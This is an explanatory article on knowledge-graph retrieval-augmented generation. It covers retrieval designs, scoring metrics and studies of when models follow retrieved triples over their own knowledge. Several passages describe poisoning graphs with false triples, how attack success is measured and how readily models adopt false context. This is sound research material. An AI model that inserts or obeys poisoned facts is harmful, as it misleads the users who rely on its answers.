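# Knowledge-graph triples in retrieval-augmented generation: how retrieved facts, true, false or biased, change a language model's answers

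## How do knowledge-graph facts reach a language model's prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and its numerical weights come to store many of the facts in that writing. The model can therefore answer many questions without being given any other information. These stored facts are usually called *parametric knowledge*, because the weights are also called parameters. In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Politecnico di Milano), Dell'Oro notes that parametric knowledge stays fixed until the model is retrained and includes nothing recent or private. A model that lacks a fact also tends to produce a plausible false one, which researchers call hallucination.

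In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up material relevant to the question in an outside source and adds it to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This retrieved material is called the *context*. The operator can update the system by changing the source, without changing the model.

Many RAG systems use passages of prose from a collection of documents as context. Graph-based RAG draws on a *knowledge graph*, which is a collection of facts. Each fact is a *triple* made up of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Cardiff, located in, Wales). The collection is called a graph because it can be drawn as a diagram, with subjects and objects as nodes and relations as labelled arrows between them.

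Retrieved triples can disagree with parametric knowledge. If the model then gives up the answer it would have given unaided and adopts the one in the context, that is an *override*. An override corrects the model when the triple is true and misleads it when the triple is false, and the steps by which the triple gets into the prompt are identical either way. (Models also sometimes ignore retrieved facts altogether.)

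### The notation

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, write a knowledge graph as

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T}), \qquad \mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities (the things the graph has facts about), $\mathcal{R}$ the set of relations and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of triples. A toy graph might have the entities Cardiff, Wales and United Kingdom, the relations "located in" and "contained in", and two triples, (Cardiff, located in, Wales) and (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom).

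Real graphs are far too big to paste into a prompt. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, put Freebase, the graph behind many of the experiments in this field, at around 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples. So the first stage is to pick out a *subgraph* $\mathcal{G}_q$ for the question $q$:

$$\mathcal{G}_q = \text{Retriever}(q; \mathcal{G}).$$

In the second stage the model $f$, with weights $\theta$, answers from a prompt that holds the question and the subgraph:

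$$a = f_\theta(\text{Prompt}[q, \mathcal{G}_q]).$$

The last line contains both sources of knowledge, the parametric knowledge in $\theta$ and the retrieved facts in $\mathcal{G}_q$. The formula does not specify which of them determines $a$ when they conflict.

### One question from start to finish

If the graph links Cardiff to the United Kingdom only through the two triples above, answering "Which sovereign state is Cardiff in?" takes two *hops*, that is, two triples in a row.

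**To find an entity**, the system has to match its name to the right node in the graph. There is more than one Cardiff, and graphs usually identify nodes by codes. In Wikidata, a public graph edited by volunteers, South Korea is Q884 and the relation "country" is P17. Research papers often skip this matching step. For example, Luo and colleagues assume that somebody has already linked the entities in each question to the graph.

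**Choosing a relation path.** A *relation path* is a sequence of relations that leads from an entity in the question to a possible answer. Here it is "located in", then "contained in". The path names no places, so it would work equally well for Swansea. Luo and colleagues favor relation paths as plans because a graph's relations are more stable than its entities.

**Retrieve the triples.** The program starts at Cardiff, looks at the triples that begin there and keeps those whose relation is "located in". That leads to Wales. From Wales it keeps the triples whose relation is "contained in", reaches the United Kingdom, and stops because the path has run out. The result, with the places filled in, is a *reasoning path*:

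$$\text{Cardiff} \xrightarrow{\text{located in}} \text{Wales} \xrightarrow{\text{contained in}} \text{United Kingdom}.$$

If several triples match at some step, the program correctly keeps them all, since a country can have three official languages. But the search checks only that a triple exists and has the right relation, not whether it is true. If the graph also contained (Wales, contained in, France), the same search would return a second path ending in France. Somebody can therefore poison a graph by adding a few false triples.

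**Triples can be written as text** in many formats, which differ a lot in length. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, wrote the same subgraphs of 50 triples in seven formats. Plain sentences took 644 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one), and N-Triples, a machine exchange format, took 2,383. Length did not predict accuracy, and N-Triples was among the best formats. Across six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the best and worst format was large for one-hop questions (0.234 on a scale from 0 to 1) and small for three-hop questions (0.036). Accuracy seemed to depend on whether the text gave relations their names or only code numbers like P17. The contrast between one-hop and three-hop questions may be due to the benchmarks, because all of the one-hop questions came from one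 benchmark and all of the three-hop questions from another.

In an earlier comparison, *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT with facts written as bracketed triples, chains of arrows and full sentences. In the main version of the system, the differences were at most about three percentage points, with bracketed triples slightly ahead. In a variant that keeps the chain of relations but omits the entities between them, full sentences scored about eight points below chains of arrows on one benchmark and nine on another. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the excessive length of the prompts. Rewriting triples as sentences can also distort them. In the paper's example, (Canberra, capital of, Australia) becomes "The capital of Canberra is Australia", which reverses the fact.

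The prompt also needs an instruction for using the facts. A *grounding instruction* tells the model to answer only from the facts supplied. Canedo's strict prompt includes one and also requires the model to quote the triples it used, while a permissive version lets the model combine the facts with what it already knows. The prompt in *Reasoning on Graphs* is less strict than Canedo's strict prompt. It tells the model to base its answer on the reasoning paths and list all possible answers, but doesn't forbid anything. Papers that compare a model with and without a graph sometimes change the instruction too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the graph.

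The model reads the instruction, the two triples and the question, and answers "United Kingdom". Any current model would say the same without the triples, so this answer is not evidence that they had any effect. To test for an effect, an experimenter has to ask the question both with and without the triples, and the comparison is informative only when the two answers could differ.

### Where the graph comes from

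A *curated graph* exists independently of the question-answering system. Wikidata and Freebase are general-purpose examples, and SNOMED CT, a graph of clinical terms, is a specialised one. A language model builds an *extracted graph* for the system from a collection of documents. It records the entities and relations it finds in each passage, then merges the results. A company that wants to ask questions about its own reports normally needs an extracted graph, since no public graph covers them.

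False facts enter the two kinds of graph by different routes. Zhao and colleagues point out that many widely used graphs take data from public sources and accept edits from users, so somebody who wants a false triple in Wikidata can write one. With an extracted graph, an outsider would more likely change the source documents, and the extraction step would then turn the false sentence into a false triple. Extraction also makes mistakes without outside interference, since the model may misread a sentence or attach a fact about one person to another with the same name.

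Curated graphs also have accidental faults, mostly because they are out of date or incomplete. Sun and colleagues describe a system that gave the wrong name for the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium because the triple in the graph still had the old one.

### Retrieval designs

The experiments on false and biased triples mostly use a handful of published systems, which differ in how they choose the subgraph and in which model gives the final answer.

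*Reasoning on Graphs* (RoG) fine-tunes (further trains) a language model on questions paired with paths through Freebase. The model generates three relation paths for a question, a search program retrieves every reasoning path that matches them, and the same model reads those paths as text and answers. The relation paths don't always fit the question. When asked where Edgar Allan Poe died, RoG produced one path to his place of death and another to his place of birth, so the model has to disregard a true but irrelevant fact when answering. The published experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was small even at the time.

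*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (GCR; Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first collects all paths of up to two hops from the entity and stores them in a prefix tree, an index of every allowed continuation of a string. A small fine-tuned model then writes out paths, and at each token the index sets the probability of any continuation not in the graph to zero. The small model also proposes an answer for each path. A general model such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini then reads the paths and proposed answers as text and gives the final answer.

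Luo and colleagues claim "zero hallucination" for these paths, which means only that every path the small model writes exists in the graph. They acknowledge in their limitations that the graph may be wrong. A path can also exist without answering the question. In one of their failure cases, the question was who plays Ken Barlow in *Coronation Street*. The graph had no triple naming the actor, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

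*Think-on-Graph* lets a language model explore the graph without extra training. At each step, the model is given, as text, the relations that lead out from its current entities and selects the most promising. It then does the same for the entities at the other end and assesses whether it has enough evidence to answer. With the published settings of three paths and three steps, one question can take up to 22 calls to the model. If the model reaches the depth limit without enough evidence, it answers from its parametric knowledge alone.

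*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) converts the question and every node and relation into vectors, lists of numbers. Vectors with similar meanings are close together. The system scores the nodes and relations closest to the question, then looks for a connected subgraph with the highest total score after subtracting a fixed amount for each link, which keeps the subgraph small. A graph neural network compresses this subgraph into a vector. The language model receives that vector, followed by the subgraph written out as text and the question. Zhao and colleagues mention only the vector when they describe the system.

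*SubgraphRAG* scores each triple separately. According to Zhao and colleagues, a small network uses the meaning of the question and the triple, along with the triple's distance from the entities in the question, to estimate how likely the triple is to be useful. The top-ranked triples go into the prompt as text.

Microsoft's *GraphRAG* (2024) extracts its graph from documents. A language model identifies entities and relationships in the text, an algorithm groups closely connected entities into "communities", and the model summarizes each community in advance. The system uses these summaries to answer broad questions about the whole collection. For a question about one entity, it retrieves the part of the graph around that entity, along with related source text. The name causes some confusion because, as Zhao and colleagues note, many authors use "GraphRAG" for any RAG system with a graph.

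In RoG, GCR, Think-on-Graph and SubgraphRAG, the answering model receives triples, or chains of them, as text. In GraphRAG, it receives prose that a model wrote from the graph. G-Retriever is the only one of the six that also passes the facts in as a vector, which a human reader can't inspect.

### Why builders choose graphs

One reason to use a knowledge graph is to answer questions that take several hops. A system can work out that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom from the facts that Cardiff is in Wales and Wales is in the United Kingdom, even if no single document contains the answer. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a benchmark with chains of up to four hops, Sun and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.0% with step-by-step prompting alone to 67.6% and 69.5% with the two variants of Think-on-Graph. They conclude that the method helps most on multi-hop questions, but they base this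 on comparisons with rival systems. Think-on-Graph improved ChatGPT's own accuracy by about 34 points on a one-hop benchmark and about 20 on CWQ. Looking up a single obscure fact therefore seems to help at least as much as chaining several.

Graphs also keep the context short once the relevant triples have been selected, because each triple carries one fact without the surrounding text of a passage. Before selection, the preprocessed piece of Freebase supplied with each benchmark question still averages more than 4,000 triples. He and colleagues built their retriever partly because graphs of about that size, written out as text, exceeded the input limits of many models at the time.

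Readers can also check a path of triples, for example by following Cardiff to Wales to the United Kingdom and seeing which step to doubt. In the stadium case, Think-on-Graph could trace its wrong answer to one outdated triple, which a user could then correct. But this tracing starts when someone suspects the answer, and a path containing a false triple looks as orderly as a correct one.

### How researchers score the answers

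Many benchmark questions have more than one right answer. In WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a set of 1,628 test questions that need one or two hops in Freebase, only about half have exactly one, and 12% have ten or more. Scoring therefore compares the set of answers the system gave with the set in the answer key.

*Precision* is the share of the given answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of the right answers that the system gave. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

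$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and runs from 0 to 1, though papers often print it as a percentage. *Exact match* is stricter and counts a question only if the two sets are identical. *Hit* is the most lenient and counts a question if at least one right answer appears anywhere in the response.

Suppose that the key for the Cardiff question is "United Kingdom" and that false triples have added other countries to what the system retrieves.

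| Answer given | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| United Kingdom, France | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | no | yes |
| United Kingdom and four false countries | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | no | yes |
| France | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no | no |

In the third row, F1 falls by two thirds and exact match fails, but the list still includes the true answer. The list serves the user badly, yet it shows very little override. Because F1 can fall steeply in such cases, recall or Hit is needed to tell whether the model dropped the true answer or only added wrong ones to it.

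These measures detect damage, but not whether it was the damage an attacker intended. *Poisoning* means adding or changing material in a knowledge source so that systems reading it give wrong answers. It is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. This rate is ambiguous when the system gives a list of answers. If the attacker wanted "France" and the system answers "United Kingdom, France", a lenient count treats that as a success. Zhao and colleagues use finer measures. One is the share of the given answers that are the attacker's, which is one half here. Another checks whether the attacker's answer comes first in the list, which it does not here. They also average the reciprocal of its rank, which is 1/2 here because "France" comes second.

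Canedo computes F1 over the words of an answer, while other studies use a set-based F1. By plain word overlap, "United States" would score 0.5 against a correct answer of "United Kingdom" because one of the two words matches, but the set-based F1 would be 0. F1 scores from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

To measure override, Dell'Oro uses two measures from *ClashEval*, an earlier study of retrieved text by Wu and colleagues. *Context bias* is the share of questions a model answers correctly unaided that it gets wrong when shown altered context. For example, a model might locate Cardiff correctly unaided but answer "France" when the context says that Wales is in France. *Prior bias* is the share of questions a model answers wrongly unaided that it still gets wrong when shown correct context. This would include a model that places Cardiff in Ireland unaided and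 still answers "Ireland" when given the true chain. A model can score high on both measures because the two percentages have different denominators.

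## When does a model follow retrieved triples over its own knowledge?

Retrieved context and a model's parametric knowledge conflict when they support different answers to the same question. The model's answer can then match the context, the parametric knowledge, or neither. Researchers studied these conflicts with prose passages before studying them with graphs, so the measures and most of the early findings come from work on prose.

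### Counting overrides

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, write $r(q)$ for the model's unaided answer to question $q$ and $r(q \mid c)$ for its answer when it also reads the context $c$. In this notation, the two biases from the previous section are

$$\text{context bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is wrong} \mid c \text{ is wrong and } r(q) \text{ is right}\,],$$

$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is wrong} \mid c \text{ is right and } r(q) \text{ is wrong}\,].$$

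The conditions after the bar determine which questions count.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions unaided and gets 60 right. The experimenter then shows it false context for those 60 and true context for the other 40, with these (invented) results:

| Questions | Model gives the context's answer | Model keeps its unaided answer | Model gives some other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right unaided, false context | 36 | 18 | 6 |
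| 40 wrong unaided, true context | 34 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, 36 + 6 = 42 answers are wrong, so context bias is 42/60, or 70%. In the second row, 2 + 4 = 6 answers are wrong, so prior bias is 6/40, or 15%.

The last column makes studies hard to compare. The formal definitions include it, but *ClashEval* leaves it out of its main results. Those results are the share of questions on which the model chose the false context, here 36/60 or 60%, and the share on which it kept its own false answer, here 2/40 or 5%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second gives a prior bias one third as large.

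A model could get a perfect score on either measure alone with a trivial strategy. If it ignored all context, its context bias would be zero but its prior bias would be 100%, and copying everything from the context would reverse the two scores.

The invented counts also show roughly when retrieval helps. If every retrieved fact were true, the model would get 94 questions right, assuming it stays right on the 60 it already knew. If every fact were false, it would get 18. With a share $t$ of true facts, it gets about $18 + 76t$, which is more than the unaided 60 once $t$ exceeds about 55%. So a system can have a context bias of 70% and still gain from retrieval on average, though this average gain doesn't protect it on a question for which somebody has deliberately planted a false triple.

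### Early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, places, dates or numbers and replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one example, the altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

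Their main model was T5, a text-generating model that they fine-tuned for question answering. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the original passage, then compared how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$) after the change. The *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The model returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases when trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and in up to 75% when trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Many other answers matched neither the passage nor the original.

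Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that swapping a name leaves a passage incoherent, so they had a language model write a complete passage supporting the false answer. One such passage states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website as proof. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results of these experiments. Models changed their answers more readily when the false evidence looked realistic, but when given evidence for both sides, they often chose the answer that agreed with their parametric knowledge. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) calls this second tendency confirmation bias.

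Kortukov and colleagues then tested the opposite situation, in which the model is wrong and the document is right. They collected questions that Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models answered wrongly unaided and supplied real passages containing the correct answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the correct answer, given in the passage, was cholera. Across six datasets, the models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases on average and to a new wrong answer in 21%.

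The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on question-answer pairs, and it fell back on memorized answers most often for questions it had seen in training or similar ones. According to Kortukov and colleagues, Si and colleagues later used the same substitution method on GPT-3 models, which kept their original answers less often. Both experiments had incoherent passages, so incoherence can't be the whole explanation. Model size also had opposite effects, with larger T5 models relying more on memory and larger GPT-3 models updating their answers more often.

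Longpre and colleagues asked whether a model would answer from a passage that contradicts something it had learned correctly, while Kortukov and colleagues asked whether a true document would correct a model's mistake. A model is probably less sure of its mistakes than of its correct answers, so if it rarely keeps a mistake after seeing a true document, that is only weak evidence that it would accept a false one.

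### Both directions in one dataset

*ClashEval* measured both kinds of error on the same models. It contains 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in these documents to varying degrees. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. The figures below use the narrower way of counting.

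| Model | Chose the false context when right unaided | Kept its wrong answer despite true context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models erred far more by accepting false documents than by rejecting true ones. The rates of rejecting true documents (second column) are close to the 0.1% to 6.2% that Kortukov and colleagues found with other models and real documents. The rates of accepting false documents (first column) vary much more, and a model's general ability doesn't explain them well. For example, GPT-4o led a popular public ranking of chatbots at the time but was second worst here.

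Including answers that matched neither source raises GPT-4o's context bias to 67.3% and its prior bias to 9.7%. Llama 3's figures change more, to 79.2% and 20.7%, because its answers often matched neither source.

Other versions of these figures exist. The text of *ClashEval* gives Claude Opus a context bias of 15.7% and a prior bias of 2.1%, half the values in the paper's own table. It also gives Opus an accuracy of 74.3%, which is the plain average of the model's accuracy on the two groups of questions. The halved figures are therefore probably shares of both groups pooled, while the table's figures are shares of the relevant group, as the definition requires. Dell'Oro reports 31.3% as GPT-4o's context bias, but in *ClashEval* that is the figure for Claude Opus.

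### Which conditions favor the context

Wu and colleagues found that models switched to the context less often when they were more confident in their own answers. They measured confidence by the probability that a model gave to the words of its unaided answer, and the pattern held on all six sets of questions.

Over their whole dataset, models also followed the context less as the altered value moved further from the truth. In one example, they asked GPT-4o in which year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The right answer is 1976, but without a document the model answered 1975. It gave the document's answer when that was 1976 or 1965, but answered 1975 again when the document gave 1899 or 2053. When the document gave 1987, the model answered 1977, which was neither its original answer nor the document's.

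In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) show that the effect of a passage's plausibility depends on the task. They first established which answer each model gave consistently across several phrasings of a question. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

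When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 (the December 2025 version) scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Plausible false passages therefore pulled the model away from answers it had given consistently, despite the instruction to disregard them. When told to answer only from the passage, the model relied on it too little, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Conflict made little difference to any model when the task was simply to copy a sentence from the passage.

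The questions were multiple-choice and GPT-4o wrote some of the passages, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. But they are evidence that conflict is a problem for more than just small or old models. Of the tasks tested, the passage-only task is most like a system instructed to base its answers on triples.

Whether a model follows retrieved facts over its own knowledge seems to depend more on how often a fact changes than on how well known it is. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes a dataset from her group that separates unchanging, changeable and disputed facts. The researchers measured how far a contradicting context shifted the model's distribution of answers. Answers about unchanging facts shifted more easily than answers about changeable ones, and changeability predicted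 the shift better than popularity did.

This is awkward for retrieval, since builders add it largely to keep changeable facts current. If the result extends to triples, a true triple naming a new office-holder would shift the model's probabilities less than a false one about someone's birthplace. Even a large shift in probabilities, though, can leave the model's final answer unchanged.

Context can also suppress parametric knowledge that it doesn't contradict. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions that need one fact from the prompt and one from memory. For example, a model is told in the prompt that Z-man was born on Earth, then asked for the shape of the planet he was born on. They first checked that each model knew the fact it needed from memory.

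On the scientific questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36% of the time with no context and 60% when it had the helpful half. The share rose from 24% to 63% for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 66% to 46% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The instructions in these tests invited the models to combine the supplied information with what they knew. This matters for triples because incomplete subgraphs are common. A model that receives only (Cardiff, located in, Wales) may fail to add that Wales is in the United Kingdom, although it would easily have answered the whole question without the triple.

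A prompt full of triples usually contains much besides the answer. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each prompt for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, context bias fell, but so did accuracy, because the models more often gave answers that came from neither the key document nor memory. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its old wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the passage. By contrast, when Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated the same passage several times, models followed it more closely in the passage-only task.

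Most of these tests use conflicts that researchers made up. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in retrieved data and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. Her group compared them with real fact-checking evidence and found other influences, including how closely a text resembles the question and how direct its language is. Triples state facts very directly, but her group studied documents.

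### Altered answers in a knowledge graph

Dell'Oro applied the *ClashEval* method to knowledge graphs. His study is a master's thesis, so it deserves more caution than peer-reviewed work, but he has published the code, and the scoring is detailed enough to re-examine.

He started from 1,462 WebQSP questions, each with its own piece of Freebase averaging about 3,900 triples. In each piece he replaced the answer entity wherever it occurred. The true answer was then gone from the graph, and a model that still gave it had almost certainly taken it from its weights. There were four degrees of change:

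- A *slight* change keeps the same kind of name, as in "Thomas Washington" for Benjamin Franklin.
- A *significant* change substitutes something from a different setting, such as "Yi Zhou".
- A *comical* change produces "Benjamjam Franklerford".
- The last version, which Dell'Oro calls *uncomprehensible*, replaces the name with eight random-looking characters.

He used three of the retrieval methods described earlier, RoG, GCR and Think-on-Graph. GPT-4.1-nano answered all the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 answered a subset of 86. For RoG and GCR, he instructed the model to rely solely on the retrieved paths and warned it that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible. The results for these two methods therefore show how models behave when strongly instructed to follow the graph.

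Dell'Oro calls an answer *adherent* if it matches the altered graph and *resistant* if it matches the original truth. In the table, the first number is the percentage of adherent answers and the second the percentage of resistant ones. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model and method | True graph | Slight | Significant | Comical | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GCR | 87 | 64 / 10 | 52 / 11 | 63 / 10 | 24 / 21 |
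| GPT-4.1-nano, RoG | 80 | 50 / 21 | 39 / 20 | 42 / 25 | 7 / 35 |
| GPT-4.1, GCR | 88 | 60 / 13 | 57 / 8 | 62 / 14 | 41 / 17 |
| GPT-4.1, RoG | 91 | 42 / 30 | 40 / 31 | 42 / 30 | 14 / 57 |

Without triples, GPT-4.1-nano answered 58% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 76% of its subset correctly. True triples made both models considerably more accurate. When the triples were false, the models usually gave the false answer more often than the true one, but a large share of answers matched neither. The rows for GPT-4.1 are imprecise because the sample is small. For example, its 60% for slight changes with GCR has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 70%.

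Comical names do not fit the pattern of falling adherence, particularly with GCR. This may be because "Benjamjam Franklerford" still looks like an answer to a question about an American statesman, whereas "Yi Zhou" looks like a retrieval error. The degrees of change may therefore not form a single scale of plausibility.

For the two biases, Dell'Oro kept only the questions for which retrieval had found at least one correct path. A path is correct if it contains a shortest route from the question entity to an answer in the graph. In an altered graph, that answer is the false one.

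| Model and method | Prior bias (true graph) | Context bias: slight | Significant | Comical | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GCR | 16% | 72% | 59% | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, RoG | 24% | 57% | 46% | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, GCR | 24% | 72% | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, RoG | 11% | 53% | 49% | 51% | 16% |

With GPT-4o's *ClashEval* figure corrected to 60.8%, context bias with RoG is below the *ClashEval* values for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, not between them as he concludes. GCR is mostly above both. He suggests that the instruction to follow the paths may partly explain GCR's high figures, but RoG's prompt contains the same instruction, so something else must cause the difference between the two methods.

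GCR supplies ten paths, and on the altered graphs about six in ten were correct by his definition. RoG writes up to three relation paths, about half of which were correct. If repetition increases the context's influence on the answer, as Sun, Bai and Dredze found for passages, the difference may arise because the false answer appears more often in GCR's prompts. The two prompts also put the paths and the instruction in a different order, which could matter too.

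Dell'Oro also finds far higher prior bias than *ClashEval* does, but much of the difference comes from how they count it. He includes every wrong answer, while the *ClashEval* table includes only those in which the model kept its original mistake. By his count, prior bias in *ClashEval* is 9.7% for GPT-4o and 15.9% for GPT-3.5, about the same as the 16% for GPT-4.1-nano with GCR.

The answer key is also a problem. Dell'Oro checked by hand 100 unaided answers that his scoring had marked wrong, and found that 44 were right but the key was incomplete, out of date or phrased differently. For example, the key lists "Jamaican Creole English Language" as something Jamaicans speak, and the scoring rejected "Patois". Only 29 of the 100 were plainly wrong. The group of questions that defines prior bias therefore includes many that the model had already answered correctly.

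Using a language model as the grader would not have been a simple fix. Sun, Bai and Dredze compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 answers and found cases where GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because it contradicted real-world facts, even though the answer matched the passage it was supposed to be graded against.

### Missing paths and unused paths

A false triple can leave an answer unchanged because the system never retrieved it or because the model didn't use it. RoG found at least one correct path for 87% of the questions in every condition, because it plans with relations and Dell'Oro changed only entities. GCR's share fell from 95% on the true graph to 85% when random characters replaced entity names, because the model that writes its paths must also produce the altered names.

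With GPT-4.1-nano on the altered graphs, missing paths account for only 14% to 25% of the answers that did not follow the graph. In the rest, the model had a correct path in its prompt but gave a different answer.

Only some of the failures to follow the altered graph show the model preferring its own knowledge. Among questions with significant changes that GPT-4.1-nano could answer unaided and for which it had a correct path, 59% of the answers with GCR followed the graph, 13% gave the true answer and 28% gave something else. With RoG, the shares were 46%, 24% and 30%. The model therefore visibly relied on its own knowledge in only a third to a half of the failures. On the true graph, the error rate for this group was 5% with GCR and 7% with RoG, so the altered names caused most of the answers that matched neither the graph nor the truth. In those cases, the model may have picked an entity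 from another path that looked more like an answer, or given a version of the name that the string matching missed.

Surprisingly, the thesis also found that knowing the right answer did little to stop GPT-4.1-nano from following an altered graph. With GCR and slight changes, the model followed the graph on 72% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided and 67% of those it had answered wrongly. For significant changes, the figures were 59% and 58%. With RoG and slight changes, they were 57% and 54%.

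This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The "wrong" group contains many answers that were right, and the questions a model answers correctly tend to be clearer, which also makes the triples easier to use. On the true graph, the model followed GCR's paths for 95% of the questions whose answers it knew and 84% of the others. From those baselines, slight changes reduced adherence by 23 points for known answers and 17 points for the others. Parametric knowledge therefore had a small effect.

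Think-on-Graph adds little evidence about override. It found no path for 77% of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and for half of them with GPT-4.1. When it did find a path in the true graph, adherence was only 29% with GPT-4.1-nano and 45% with GPT-4.1. On the altered graphs, adherence never exceeded 7%. A user would rarely have received a false answer from the graph, but only because the graph contributed so little. The published results for Think-on-Graph are far better, and Dell'Oro leaves the cause of the failures to later work.

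These results don't show whether a model is more likely to accept a false fact as a triple than as a sentence. *ClashEval* and the thesis differ in their models, questions and instructions as well as in the form of the context. A fair test would give one model the same false fact once as a triple and once in prose, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, but neither study did this. The earlier comparisons of triple formats by Canedo and in *Think-on-Graph* don't answer the question either, because they measured accuracy on an unaltered graph.

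### Inside the model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. When the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, the weights raise the probability of one continuation and the prompt raises that of another. Interpretability researchers try to find the components responsible for each effect. One candidate is the attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is writing.

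According to Sun, Bai and Dredze, Jin and colleagues (2024) identified some attention heads that specialize in memory and others in context. They could shift the balance by disabling or modifying the heads that caused the conflict. Li and colleagues (2025) also intervene while the model is running, in two steps, each targeting the context heads or the memory heads. On this account, context overrides memory when the context heads contribute more to the next token than the memory heads do. That would fit the behavioral results on confidence and repetition, although those experiments did not examine heads.

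Researchers had often assumed that a language model stores most facts in the neurons of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Augenstein's group found that it could remove most of these neurons without significantly changing the model's predictions. The group suspects that attention weights also store knowledge, in which case the model would use some of the same components to recall facts and to read the context. The group also compared two ways of tracing a prediction to its source, through influential neurons and through influential training examples, and the two gave different explanations for the same predictions.

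A later study from the group, by Islam and colleagues (2025), covers cases where context and memory support or complete each other as well as cases where they conflict. When checking claims, models often leaned toward the context if it conflicted with their memory. They relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where there were fewer conflicts. Augenstein thinks researchers still poorly understand how and when these systems use or ignore their context. The findings about attention heads and neurons also don't show whether a model processes triples the same way as sentences, since a chain of names and arrows gives the heads a different arrangement of tokens.

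## How much of the effect comes from the instruction and not the triples?

A prompt with retrieved triples also includes an instruction for using them, and a model may follow the triples only because of that instruction. The experiments in the previous section can't rule this out. Dell'Oro told his models to rely solely on the retrieved paths, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly used a neutral instruction to use the context. Canedo, a researcher at Siemens, examined the effects of the triples and the instruction together in a September 2026 preprint.

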